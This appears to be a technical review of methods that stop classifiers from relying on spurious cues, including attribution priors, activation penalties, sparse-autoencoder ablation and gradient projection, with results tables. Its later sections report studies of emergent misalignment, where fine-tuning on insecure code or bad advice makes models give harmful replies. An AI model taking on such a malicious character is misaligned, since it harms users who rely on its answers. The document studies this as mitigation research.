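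The second model can learn from a few hand-labelled words, a different task or a language model. If its source contains a spurious cue, the second model may pass that cue on to the classifier.

### Sorting words into spurious and genuine

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, trained a model to predict whether a word's correlation with the label is spurious. They looked for pairs of sentences that are nearly the same except for that word. In their film review data, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one. This suggests that "refreshing" matters. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matches "under the direction of Kevin", and both sentences are positive, so the director's name probably doesn't matter.

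The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a classifier with one weight per word and select the words with the largest weights, about 300 per dataset.
2. For each sentence that contains a selected word w, take the five words on either side. Use BERT to find the most similar context in a sentence without w.
3. Compute the average difference between the label y_s of each sentence and the label y_s* of its match, where labels are +1 or −1: τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*).
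4. Ask people to label some of the words as spurious or genuine. Train a second classifier on these words, using τ_w, the similarity of the matches and a few other measurements.
5. Apply this word classifier to the remaining words to get each one's probability of being spurious.

The hand-labelled words are needed because τ_w can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the sentences with "Spielberg" are positive, so their average label is 0.8. If the words expressing the judgement are more than five words away, the matches may be positive only half the time, with an average label of zero. "Spielberg" then has a τ_w of 0.8, which a genuine word might also have. The quality of the matches helps to separate the two cases. In the word classifier for film reviews, their average similarity had a weight of 1.3, compared with 0.8 for τ_w.

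The table shows the AUC for telling spurious words from genuine ones. In the last column, the word classifier learned from the other dataset for the same task.

| Dataset | Hand-labelled words | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

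On average, predictions were only slightly less accurate in a new domain, but they were only moderately accurate even in the original one. For toxic comments, for example, the word classifier listed "parasites" among the words most likely to be spurious. Wang and Culotta attribute many errors to words that are too rare to have good matches.

They then removed words from the text classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They mentioned softer priors on word weights or attention but did not test them.

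They did measure robustness, testing separately on sentences where a spurious word suggests the wrong label, such as negative sentences with "Spielberg", and sentences where it suggests the right one. On the misleading sentences, AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. On the other sentences, it fell by about 20 points in both datasets. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because the spurious words had been helping the classifier there, but removing genuine words probably contributed.

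Accuracy on misleading sentences also rose by up to 20 points for toxic comments and 30 for toxic tweets. These gains are weaker evidence because the misleading sentences were all harmless, so a classifier that simply labelled fewer sentences toxic would also have done better on them.

### Turning highlights into attention

In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a model on beer reviews to convert human highlights into attention weights, then applied it to hotel reviews. They converted the highlights because an annotator either marks a word or doesn't, whereas attention can give "clean" far more weight than "was" in the same highlighted phrase.

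The beer data had 30,000 to 43,000 labelled reviews for each of three aspects (look, aroma and palate). A program highlighted these reviews by searching for short excerpts from which a classifier could predict the label. People highlighted 200 labelled reviews for each of three hotel aspects. The method also used 14,472 unlabelled hotel reviews.

Three parts train together. An LSTM classifier learns to predict the beer labels, which produces attention weights a for each review. Another layer transforms its hidden activations so that beer and hotel reviews have similar distributions. Finally, a generator receives the transformed activations, the highlights, and how often each word occurs in highlights for that task. It predicts attention weights â, with the loss

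max(0, 0.9 − cos(a, â))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of weights are proportional, and the loss is zero once they are similar enough. The generator then converts the human highlights on the 200 hotel reviews into attention weights. A new hotel classifier trains on the labels and these weights, with λ times the cosine distance as its prior loss.

| Training of the hotel classifier | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
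|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Attention matched to the highlights | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Attention matched to the converted highlights | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
| Attention matched to that of a classifier trained on many hotel reviews | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

All figures are accuracies in percent. Using the highlights directly gave a clear improvement on only one aspect, while using the converted highlights helped on all three. To match these results, a classifier without highlights needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews. Highlighting therefore saves considerable annotation time, even if it doubles the time spent on each review.

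But these tests measure only in-domain accuracy. The conversion could even increase reliance on spurious features. It reduced the cosine distance between the highlights and the attention of the classifier trained on many hotel reviews from 0.52–0.59 to 0.24–0.31. Bao and colleagues treat that attention as the ideal, but the classifier learned from labels alone, so it may attend to cues that annotators had good reason to leave unmarked.

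### Predicting importance from a feature's properties

Both of these methods finish the second model before training the final classifier, whereas *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge* trains the two together. Here m_i describes a property of input i. For example, if the inputs are genes, m_i might record whether gene i regulates others. The second model g learns which properties are associated with high attributions in the classifier, while the prior loss moves the classifier's attributions towards g's predictions.

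The experiments used artificial data with irrelevant features added, and medical data on Alzheimer's disease and leukaemia. They measured prediction error and did not include text or a spurious cue. A feature uncorrelated with the label is much easier to ignore than a spurious cue that predicts the label.

With text, joint training could spread reliance on a cue from some words to others. Suppose the only property is whether a word is a person's name, and the classifier's attributions are 0.6 for "Spielberg", 0.6 for "Scorsese" and zero for "Kevin". If the distance is the squared difference, the best single prediction for names is the mean, 0.4. The prior loss then lowers the first two attributions but raises the one for "Kevin", which the classifier had correctly ignored. A person who knew that names were irrelevant would set the target to zero for all three.

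### Attributions from a language model

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) measures how a language model's predictions change when words are missing, rather than asking the model to highlight words as Mihaila did. These attributions come from Llama-3-8B. The classifier, the much smaller RoBERTa, identifies what a user wants, such as which of 77 kinds of banking request a message contains.

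The paper starts from a problem with LIME, an existing method that hides random words and fits a weight to each word from the resulting changes in probability. In the banking data, some classes shared many of their highest-scoring words, and an ordinary RoBERTa made most of its errors on these classes. Given a request to check an alarm, LIME might emphasise "alarm", which is equally common in requests to set one, rather than "check", which distinguishes the two.

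Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP) adds task instructions and a list of all the classes to the prompt, then computes the attributions.

1. Make 100 versions of the text with random words hidden. For version i, the vector m_i contains 1 for each visible word and 0 for each hidden one.
2. Compute the language model's probability p_i for the correct class, and convert it to z_i = −1/log p_i.
3. Find the word scores α that minimise Σ_i (z_i − α · m_i)² + 0.1 × |α|².

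For example, the two-word request "check alarm" can be scored by hiding one word at a time. If the language model sees only "alarm" and assigns equal probability to three alarm classes, p is 1/3 and z is 0.91. If it sees only "check" and gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, z is 1.96. The scores are then 0.83 for "alarm" and 1.78 for "check".

No term in this formula penalises words that several classes share, so the correction depends entirely on how the language model responds to the list of classes. The conversion in the second step also exaggerates differences between probabilities close to 1, since z is 9.5 for a probability of 0.9 and 99.5 for 0.99.

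The hybrid prior gives each word either the average or the maximum of three scores, which come from CAP, LIME, and the Integrated Gradients of a RoBERTa model already trained in the usual way. The prior loss is the squared distance between the prior's scores and the new classifier's Integrated Gradients, with λ = 1.

The table shows accuracy in percent. HWU64 contains 64 kinds of everyday request. GPT-4o created the altered texts by adding words from a similar class or replacing some of the original words with them.

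| Prior | HWU64, 5 examples per class | Altered texts | Banking, 5 examples per class | Altered texts | Banking, all training data | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.56 | 62.36 | 74.04 | 53.82 | 92.63 | 70.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 77.04 | 65.80 | 79.09 | 56.57 | 93.02 | 77.91 |
| LIME | 77.13 | 66.96 | 78.50 | 56.96 | 92.82 | 75.85 |
| CAP | 76.57 | 66.31 | 78.83 | 57.24 | 93.41 | 78.20 |
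| Hybrid | 79.09 | 70.63 | 78.63 | 58.05 | 93.51 | 84.97 |

Only the altered texts test robustness, and they favour CAP because its scores determined which words GPT-4o used. The labels treated as correct for these texts are also doubtful. For example, replacing "set" with "check" in a request about an alarm changes what the user is asking for. The paper describes such substitutions as attempts to mislead the classifier, but its prompt tells GPT-4o to make sure the new text belongs to the other class.

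The Integrated Gradients prior comes from a RoBERTa trained on the same examples, so it adds no outside knowledge. With all the training data, it still produced about half of the hybrid prior's gain on altered banking texts (7.6 of 14.7 points). With five examples per class, it gave the highest accuracy on unaltered banking texts. Some of the benefit therefore probably comes from regularisation, as it did when Herrewijnen and colleagues supervised attention with random tokens. A prior with shuffled scores would have been a useful control.

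### When the source relies on the same shortcut

A prior taken from a language model is worse than no prior if the model has learned the same spurious association that the classifier should avoid. Suppose the language model associates "Spielberg" with praise. Hiding the name lowers the model's probability for "positive", so the name gets a high attribution, say 0.3. A classifier that correctly ignores the name gives it an attribution of 0, which is a squared error of 0.09 on that token, and training pushes the classifier to use the name.

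The overlap between LIME's shared keywords and RoBERTa's errors shows that a prior can be least helpful on the classes a classifier already confuses. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* argues that training on LIME's scores may make this confusion worse. Its overall results don't show this, since the LIME prior improved accuracy on all three datasets tested and beat CAP on altered texts in two of them. However, the paper does not report how the LIME prior changed errors on the confused classes, so the averages could hide an increase there. The overlap also doesn't directly show that a prior passes on a spurious feature, because "alarm" is relevant to the task, though not sufficient to tell the classes apart.

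More direct evidence comes from knowledge distillation, in which a small student model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher model. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled models for language inference, paraphrase detection and image classification. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance was usually larger for students than for their teachers, and a better teacher did not reliably narrow it. With the smallest student and ordinary training, replacing a medium-sized teacher with a larger one increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

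When Cheng and colleagues compared distilled students with models of the same size trained without a teacher, out-of-domain performance on text differed by no more than about a point. The gap between in-domain and out-of-domain performance was larger after distillation mainly because in-domain performance had improved, so it does not prove that the teachers passed on their shortcuts.

Small models may simply rely more on spurious cues than larger ones do. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) planted a cue in network-traffic data that agreed with the class 90% of the time. Flipping the cue lowered the teacher's F1 by 0.10 and the small models' F1 by about 0.19, whether or not those models had learned from the teacher. When only the teacher had seen the cue, its student became overconfident but was no less accurate.

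However, distillation transfers only probabilities. An attribution prior also specifies which words should produce them, so it could pass on a shortcut more directly. No one has tested any of the four methods above by planting a cue in the source of the prior and checking whether the classifier learns it. Wang and Culotta's method has the best protection, because people decide which example words are spurious. For the others, a developer could at least inspect the words with the highest average scores before training.

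### A generative model of activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learned a prior on hidden activations. They trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model. They call it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). The information bottleneck usually compares activations with a bell curve instead of a learned prior like this one.

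Training mixes a real activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + tε

The network receives z_t and t, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Moving in the opposite direction removes the noise. If an activation were the single number 2 and the noise were −1, then z_t would be 0.5 at t = 0.5 and the direction would be −3. Subtracting half of that from z_t gives 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the original value. In practice, z_t and t don't determine the original value, so the predicted direction leads back towards activations typical of the language model.

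A learned prior is useful for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a concept direction to its activations. Strong steering produces unnatural activations and garbled text. Luo and colleagues add noise to the steered activation up to t = 0.5, then remove it in 20 steps. They tested this on positive sentiment, personas such as an "evil" one, and 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few units from a large set. In all three tests, the text was more fluent at the same concept strength.

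They also used the GLP's internal units to detect concepts. In each of 113 tasks, a probe used a single number to predict a property of a text, such as whether an athlete plays baseball. The table shows average AUC.

| Source of the number | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Hidden activation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Neuron inside a Llama layer | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GLP unit | 0.84 | 0.87 |

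*Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) found that single GLP units also beat sparse autoencoders on 105 of 110 concepts in a protein language model. The paper attributes most of this advantage to better arranging information that the autoencoder already captured. As of December 2026, no published work appears to use a GLP to stop a classifier relying on spurious features.

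An unmodified GLP would not remove spurious cues. It learns which activations are typical, and a review that mentions Spielberg produces typical activations. The GLP has no information about the classifier's labels, so it can't distinguish a spurious cue from a relevant feature. Denoising might even restore a cue that a developer had removed, if the cue usually occurs with the remaining features.

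Its units could be more useful, because a developer might find one that represents the cue and switch it off. Sparse autoencoders already have a standard test of this kind. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a version in which a classifier predicts a person's profession from data where profession correlates with gender. The experimenter sets the units that encode gender to zero, then measures accuracy on balanced data. Luo and colleagues did not run this test. Units that represent concepts are not enough by themselves, since *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found that detectors of malicious prompts learned dataset-specific shortcuts from sparse-autoencoder features too.

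Another approach trains a generative model for each class and chooses the class under which a text is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) does this with models of the inputs rather than activations. It reports the best results to date on five image and text benchmarks where the test data differ from the training data. A generative model must account for all the features, including those an ordinary classifier may ignore once a cue predicts the labels.

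Suppose a cue agrees with the label in 95% of training texts, and three genuine words each agree in 80%, independently of one another within each class. The cue adds ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 to the log-odds of the class it indicates, and each genuine word adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.4. If the cue indicates the wrong class and all three words indicate the right one, the words outweigh the cue by 4.2 to 2.9. With only one genuine word, even one that agrees in 90% of texts, the cue outweighs it by 2.9 to 2.2. A generative classifier therefore still uses the cue, but is less likely to neglect the other evidence. Applying this approach to activations would require a separate GLP for each class or one that takes the class as an input, and the existing GLP is neither.

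## Penalising chosen directions and units inside the network

Developers can also act on hidden activations without using a second model to predict what they should be. They can keep the activations close to those of the pretrained network, shrink them where a known cue appears, or remove the direction that encodes the cue.

### Holding words near their original meaning

Fine-tuning can change how a network represents a word. Chew and colleagues showed this with their filtered Amazon reviews, in which "book" signalled a positive label and "movie" a negative one, and with a set of online comments filtered so that "people" occurred only in toxic ones. They ran single words through RoBERTa, averaged the last layer's activations for each word, and looked for the words with the most similar vectors.

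| Word | Similar words before fine-tuning | Similar words after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "movie" | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
| "book" | store, library, material | perfect, remarkable, benefited |
| "people" | women, group, citizens | idiots, stupidity, coward |

Moving "movie" towards "disappointing" lowers the classification loss, because the classification head can then treat the two words alike. The simple model with one weight per word similarly gave "performances" a large positive weight.

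The drift also occurs in unfiltered data. In the SST film reviews, 92% of the texts with "Spielberg" are positive. Before fine-tuning, the name's neighbours were similar names, such as "Goldberg". Afterwards, they included "exquisite" and "remarkable".

Chew and colleagues measured the drift with a second classifier, trained on unfiltered data. They ran it on a word's 100 nearest neighbours from before fine-tuning and the 100 from after, then computed the average change in predicted probability. The change was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" but 0.03 for "film", which the filtering had not tied to either class.

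Their remedy is a prior loss that keeps each token's activation h_i pointing in the same direction as h_i⁰, its activation in the pretrained network:

prior loss = Σ_i (1 − cos(h_i, h_i⁰))

If fine-tuning turns an activation from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Doubling the original activation to (2, 0) gives a loss of 0. A variant instead penalises changes in the network's weights, using the sum of (θ_k − θ_k⁰)² over all weights. Chew and colleagues also tried freezing the pretrained network and training either the classification head alone or the head together with extra vectors that the network processes along with the text.

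The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs. "Ordinary texts" are unfiltered test texts that contain a cue word.

| Training of RoBERTa | Reviews with the same bias | Ordinary reviews | Comments with the same bias | Ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Activations held near the original | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Weights held near the original | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
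| Frozen network, head only | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Frozen network, extra vectors | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Standard, then head retrained on unfiltered data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

Every restriction greatly reduced reliance on the cue, and none needed a list of suspect words. Penalising changes in the weights came within about four points of training on unfiltered reviews, and barely reduced performance on reviews with the same bias.

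But drift can't be the whole explanation. In a frozen network the vector for "movie" doesn't move at all, yet the classifier with only a trained head still lost 12 points on ordinary reviews. The head can learn to use that original vector as a cue. The penalty on activations reduced the drift of "movie" to 2.28 points, compared with 4.83 for the penalty on weights, but the classifier with the weight penalty was clearly more accurate on ordinary reviews.

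The penalty may work unusually well on filtered reviews. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used the same penalty on weights for natural language inference, where it improved transfer to other datasets by only about one point. One possible reason is that "movie" is unrelated to sentiment until fine-tuning links them, whereas a word like "nobody" already expresses negation, so a classifier can associate it with contradiction without changing its representation.

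The method also preserves any unwanted association that the network learned in pretraining, as Chew and colleagues acknowledge. They tried values of λ from 1 to 20,000 on the Amazon reviews, and values that raised accuracy on biased texts generally lowered it on ordinary ones. Choosing λ well therefore again depends on knowing the cue.

The drift can at least help find cues. Annotators judged five or six of the ten words with the largest drift in each dataset to be spurious. But the words they judged spurious in SST include "not" and "problem", which often do affect the sentiment of a review.

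Applying a penalty equally to every word also slows useful learning. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) argues for a loss that explicitly acts on spurious information in the embedding space. It contrasts this with indirect methods, such as penalising the size of the last layer's activations.

### Penalising activations where the cue sits

If the developer knows where the cue is, the penalty can be limited to that place. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, did this for convolutional networks, which process images. These networks keep a map of the image in each layer, so the activations computed from the top left corner stay near the top left. Let A_l(p) be the sum of the activations at position p in layer l, and let M_l(p) be 1 where the cue sits and 0 elsewhere. For L penalised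 layers,

prior loss = (1/L) Σ_l Σ_p M_l(p) × |A_l(p)|

Like attention supervision, this loss needs no second derivatives. With a ResNet-18 network, training ran at 36.7 steps per second, compared with 38.5 without a penalty and 12.5 with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

The experiments used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia and knee X-rays to grade arthritis. Zhang and colleagues printed short strings of letters in the corners of the training images, one string per class. In the tests below, they swapped the strings between the two chest classes and assigned them at random to the knee images. The table shows F1 for the chest X-rays (higher is better) and the average error in grades for the knee X-rays (lower is better), all averaged over five runs.

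| Training | Chest, DenseNet | Chest, ResNet | Chest, VGG | Knee, DenseNet | Knee, ResNet | Knee, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without letters | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Letters, no penalty | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.59 |
| Letters, gradient penalty | 0.429 | 0.891 | 0.928 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Letters, activation penalty | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

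The activation penalty gave results close to those of training on clean images in every case. The gradient penalty worked on chest images with two of the networks, but left the networks relying heavily on the letters in the knee images. It failed with DenseNet on chest images because the search for λ settled on 0.0000001, so the network trained with almost no penalty.

Zhang and colleagues also examined activations inside the networks. For the VGG network trained on knee images with the gradient penalty, only 2% of the area covered by letters fell in the quarter of the image with the largest input gradients, but all of it fell in the quarter with the largest activations in the deepest layer they examined. For a network trained on clean images, the figure in that layer was 2%. The penalty had therefore corrected the input gradients without removing the cue from deeper in the network, a failure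 that Sundararajan and colleagues' counterexample had shown to be possible.

Marking the cue by hand in every image takes a long time, so Zhang and colleagues tried using another network to mark it. They trained this network on a set of clean images 1% the size of the full training set, and penalised the regions to which it was least sensitive. On chest images with the letters swapped, DenseNet then scored 0.935, although the network that supplied the marks scored only 0.668. With random marks, DenseNet scored 0.302. On knee images, the approach worked partly for DenseNet and poorly for the other two models.

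Zhang and colleagues left other kinds of network to future work, and their formula would need changes to work on BERT. A convolution passes information only to neighbouring positions, so extending the marked area by a pixel is enough. In BERT, attention can copy information about "movie" into the vector of any other token in the first layer, and a penalty at the position of "movie" would not affect those copies. BERT also rescales each token's vector in every layer, so it is hard to shrink one word's vector without changing the others.

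A version for text could instead compare the activations at all positions with those for the same text after replacing the cue, and penalise the difference:

prior loss = Σ_i |h_i(text) − h_i(text with the cue replaced)|²

This requires a second pass through the network but still needs no second derivatives. Like other penalties on listed words, it would also discourage legitimate uses of the word.

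### Removing a direction

Once the layers have mixed the tokens, a cue may no longer have a position, but it can still have a direction. Let v be a concept direction of length 1, such as the one for the mention of an actor. The amount of h that lies along v is the product v · h, and subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2v from h gives h′ = (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. A softer version keeps h and adds the penalty λ(v · h)², here 4λ, to the training loss.

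Someone has to find v first. One way is to take the average activation of texts with the cue, subtract the average of texts without it, and scale the result to length 1. Another is to use the units of a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum:

h ≈ z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + constant

Here z_j measures how active unit j is, and d_j is its direction. Setting z_j to zero removes z_j d_j from the activation. This removes only what unit j contributes for the given text, whereas the projection above removes everything along d_j.

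*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) used such units to stop a classifier from relying on gender when telling professors from nurses. All the professors in the training biographies were men and all the nurses were women. Gender therefore predicted every label, so neither reweighting these examples nor training further on them could favour profession over gender.

1. Train a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.
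2. Find the autoencoder units that affect its predictions. There were 67.
3. Inspect each unit by hand, using the texts that activate it most and the words whose probability it changes. The researchers judged 55 units irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women.
4. Set those 55 to zero.
5. If accuracy has suffered, train the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

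The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The second column below shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relation. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Match with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Units removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
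| Units removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns together imply the classifier's accuracy when gender was misleading. The original classifier correctly classified 99.3% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. Removing the units changed these figures to 92.5% and 84.5%, and retraining changed them to 95.1% and 91.1%. The classifier lost nearly all of its reliance on gender without any labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

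The language model's individual neurons were much less useful. Almost none had a meaning that a person could recognise, so Marks and colleagues gave up on judging them by hand. Even choosing neurons with the help of gender labels (fourth row) left a large gap.

Marks and colleagues say the method doesn't require knowing the cue in advance. In principle this is true, because a person can notice a suspicious unit without looking for it. But they chose this dataset for its gender cue, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would spot an unexpected cue. The method also can't remove what the autoencoder fails to capture. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts and reports a further 1.7% gain in profession accuracy.

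### When the direction also carries task information

Removing a direction can damage the classifier, because the direction that predicts the cue is rarely free of information about the task.

Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional activation is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, while the second is 0.8 if the review mentions Spielberg and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that 80% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, compared with 50% of the rest. The average activation is then (0.6, 0.8) for reviews with the name and (0, 0) for those without it, and the difference is the v from the earlier example. This direction captures sentiment as well as the name because the two are correlated in the data.

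Removing v leaves all the reviews on a single line. Positive and negative reviews without the name are at 0.8 and −0.8, while those with the name are at 0.32 and −1.28. The averages for reviews with and without the name are now equal, so by that measure the removal worked perfectly. But positive reviews that mention Spielberg are much closer to the boundary than before, and the name now counts against a review. Removing the direction (0, 1) instead would have left the sentiment unchanged.

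Searching more carefully for v doesn't necessarily help. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) gives conditions under which a linear classifier that maximises the margin between two classes will use a correlated feature even when the intended feature predicts every label. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) therefore estimates the cue and task directions together, so that training can assign the part they share to the right direction.

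Experiments with larger models show how much a removal can harm performance. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment on professions with two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. In the fourth row of the table, the classifier's only input is how strongly each text relates to a set of named concepts.

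| Method | Profession, 2B | Worst group, 2B | Profession, 9B | Worst group, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Units removed | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| Units removed, then retrained | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

On Pythia, removing the units produced most of the improvement by itself. On the Gemma models, it raised profession accuracy by only a few points, and retraining produced the rest of the improvement. Since retraining changed only the linear classifier, the remaining units must still have contained nearly all the information about profession, but the old classifier had depended on the removed units. The retraining step is therefore essential in these models, although Marks and colleagues described it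 as optional.

Yin and colleagues also proposed a faster way to find the units. They fit a linear model that predicts the label from the units' activity, with a penalty on the number of units used, instead of intervening on the network to measure each unit's effect. On the 9B model, this cut the time from 908 seconds to 107, not counting the time people need to inspect the units. Accuracy was about the same, at 96.9% after retraining.

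### Blocking what fine-tuning adds

Removing units from a finished classifier leaves it tuned to activations that no longer exist. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this by deleting the unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning, so the network has to learn the task without them. The method still needs a person or a set of labels to identify the directions, and deleting them also removes any legitimate use the pretrained network made of them.

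*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called GRASP, which leaves the feature in place but stops fine-tuning from increasing the network's reliance on it. GRASP also needs no labels for the cue.

GRASP works with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models that freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction ΔW to add to it. A simple correction has an input direction q and an output direction u. When the layer's input has a component along q, the correction adds a multiple of u to the output. GRASP has three stages.

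1. Fine-tune the model in the usual way, cue and all.
2. In each corrected matrix, find the one pair of directions u and q that accounts for the largest part of ΔW.
3. Discard the corrections and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove the part of the gradient g that would strengthen this pair: g′ = g − (uᵀ g q) u qᵀ

The second stage assumes that the cue pushes the weights the same way in every example, while a complex task pushes them in many ways. Suppose each of 100 examples pushes the weights by 1 along the cue's pair of directions and by 1 along one of ten task pairs, with the examples split evenly among the ten. The pushes add up to 100 along the cue's pair and 10 along each task pair, so the pair with the largest total belongs to the cue.

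A layer turns q into u with strength uᵀ W q. Suppose this strength is 0.5 in the pretrained model and would rise to 2 in ordinary fine-tuning. Deleting the feature would reduce its contribution to 0, whereas GRASP holds the strength at 0.5, so the network can still use the feature as it did before. In practice, the strength still changes slightly because the standard optimiser rescales the gradient after the projection. In one of the models, GRASP reduced the share of the correction along u and q by an average factor of 49.

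All three experiments used models that generate text, not classifiers. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters to write insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The cue here is the malicious character that all the training examples share. The researchers wanted the model to learn to write insecure code without taking on that character.

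| Method | Labels needed | Misaligned replies to general questions | Insecure code on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | Yes | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | Yes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
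| GRASP, 2 passes | No | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | No | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The misalignment rates exclude incoherent replies. With 800 test replies, the difference between 0.5% and zero is about four replies, so GRASP's clearer advantage over the best version of CAFT is that it kept more of the skill.

The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one, the researchers trained it on subtly bad medical advice and measured misaligned replies on other subjects and how closely its medical answers followed the style of the training data. In the other, they trained it on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts, and measured its political lean on other subjects. For comparison, they deleted the directions that GRASP had found, either during training or only when the model was in use.

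| Method | Misaligned replies | Medical style (0–5) | Probability of a right-leaning reply | Content of financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Directions deleted during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Directions deleted in use | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

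GRASP offered a good compromise on medical advice, but deletion during training kept more of the style. On financial advice, GRASP had the best scores of the fine-tuned models. But fine-tuning had made the advice much worse, and the original model beat every fine-tuned model on both measures. The financial experiment shows that GRASP limits a side effect, but not that it preserves a useful skill.

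GRASP is also hard to apply to text classifiers because its identification step works only if the task is spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose their datasets to meet this condition, but a classifier with two classes may need little more than one direction, from negative to positive. In a film review dataset where "Spielberg" is a weak cue, the largest pair of directions could easily be the sentiment itself. Their proof gives no guarantee in such a case, which they regard as a strength because the method then doesn't identify a false cue. But the algorithm still blocks the largest pair, whatever it represents. They suggest inspecting the directions first, which requires the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

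### Whether a removed cue comes back

Blocking one direction doesn't stop a network from encoding the same cue in another. In the first GRASP experiment, when a labelled direction was blocked, much of the misalignment returned in the second pass through the data, while the skill improved. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model found new directions for the malicious character. With GRASP's own directions, the misalignment did not return in this way over three passes. One possible reason is that GRASP finds a separate pair of directions for each corrected matrix from the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

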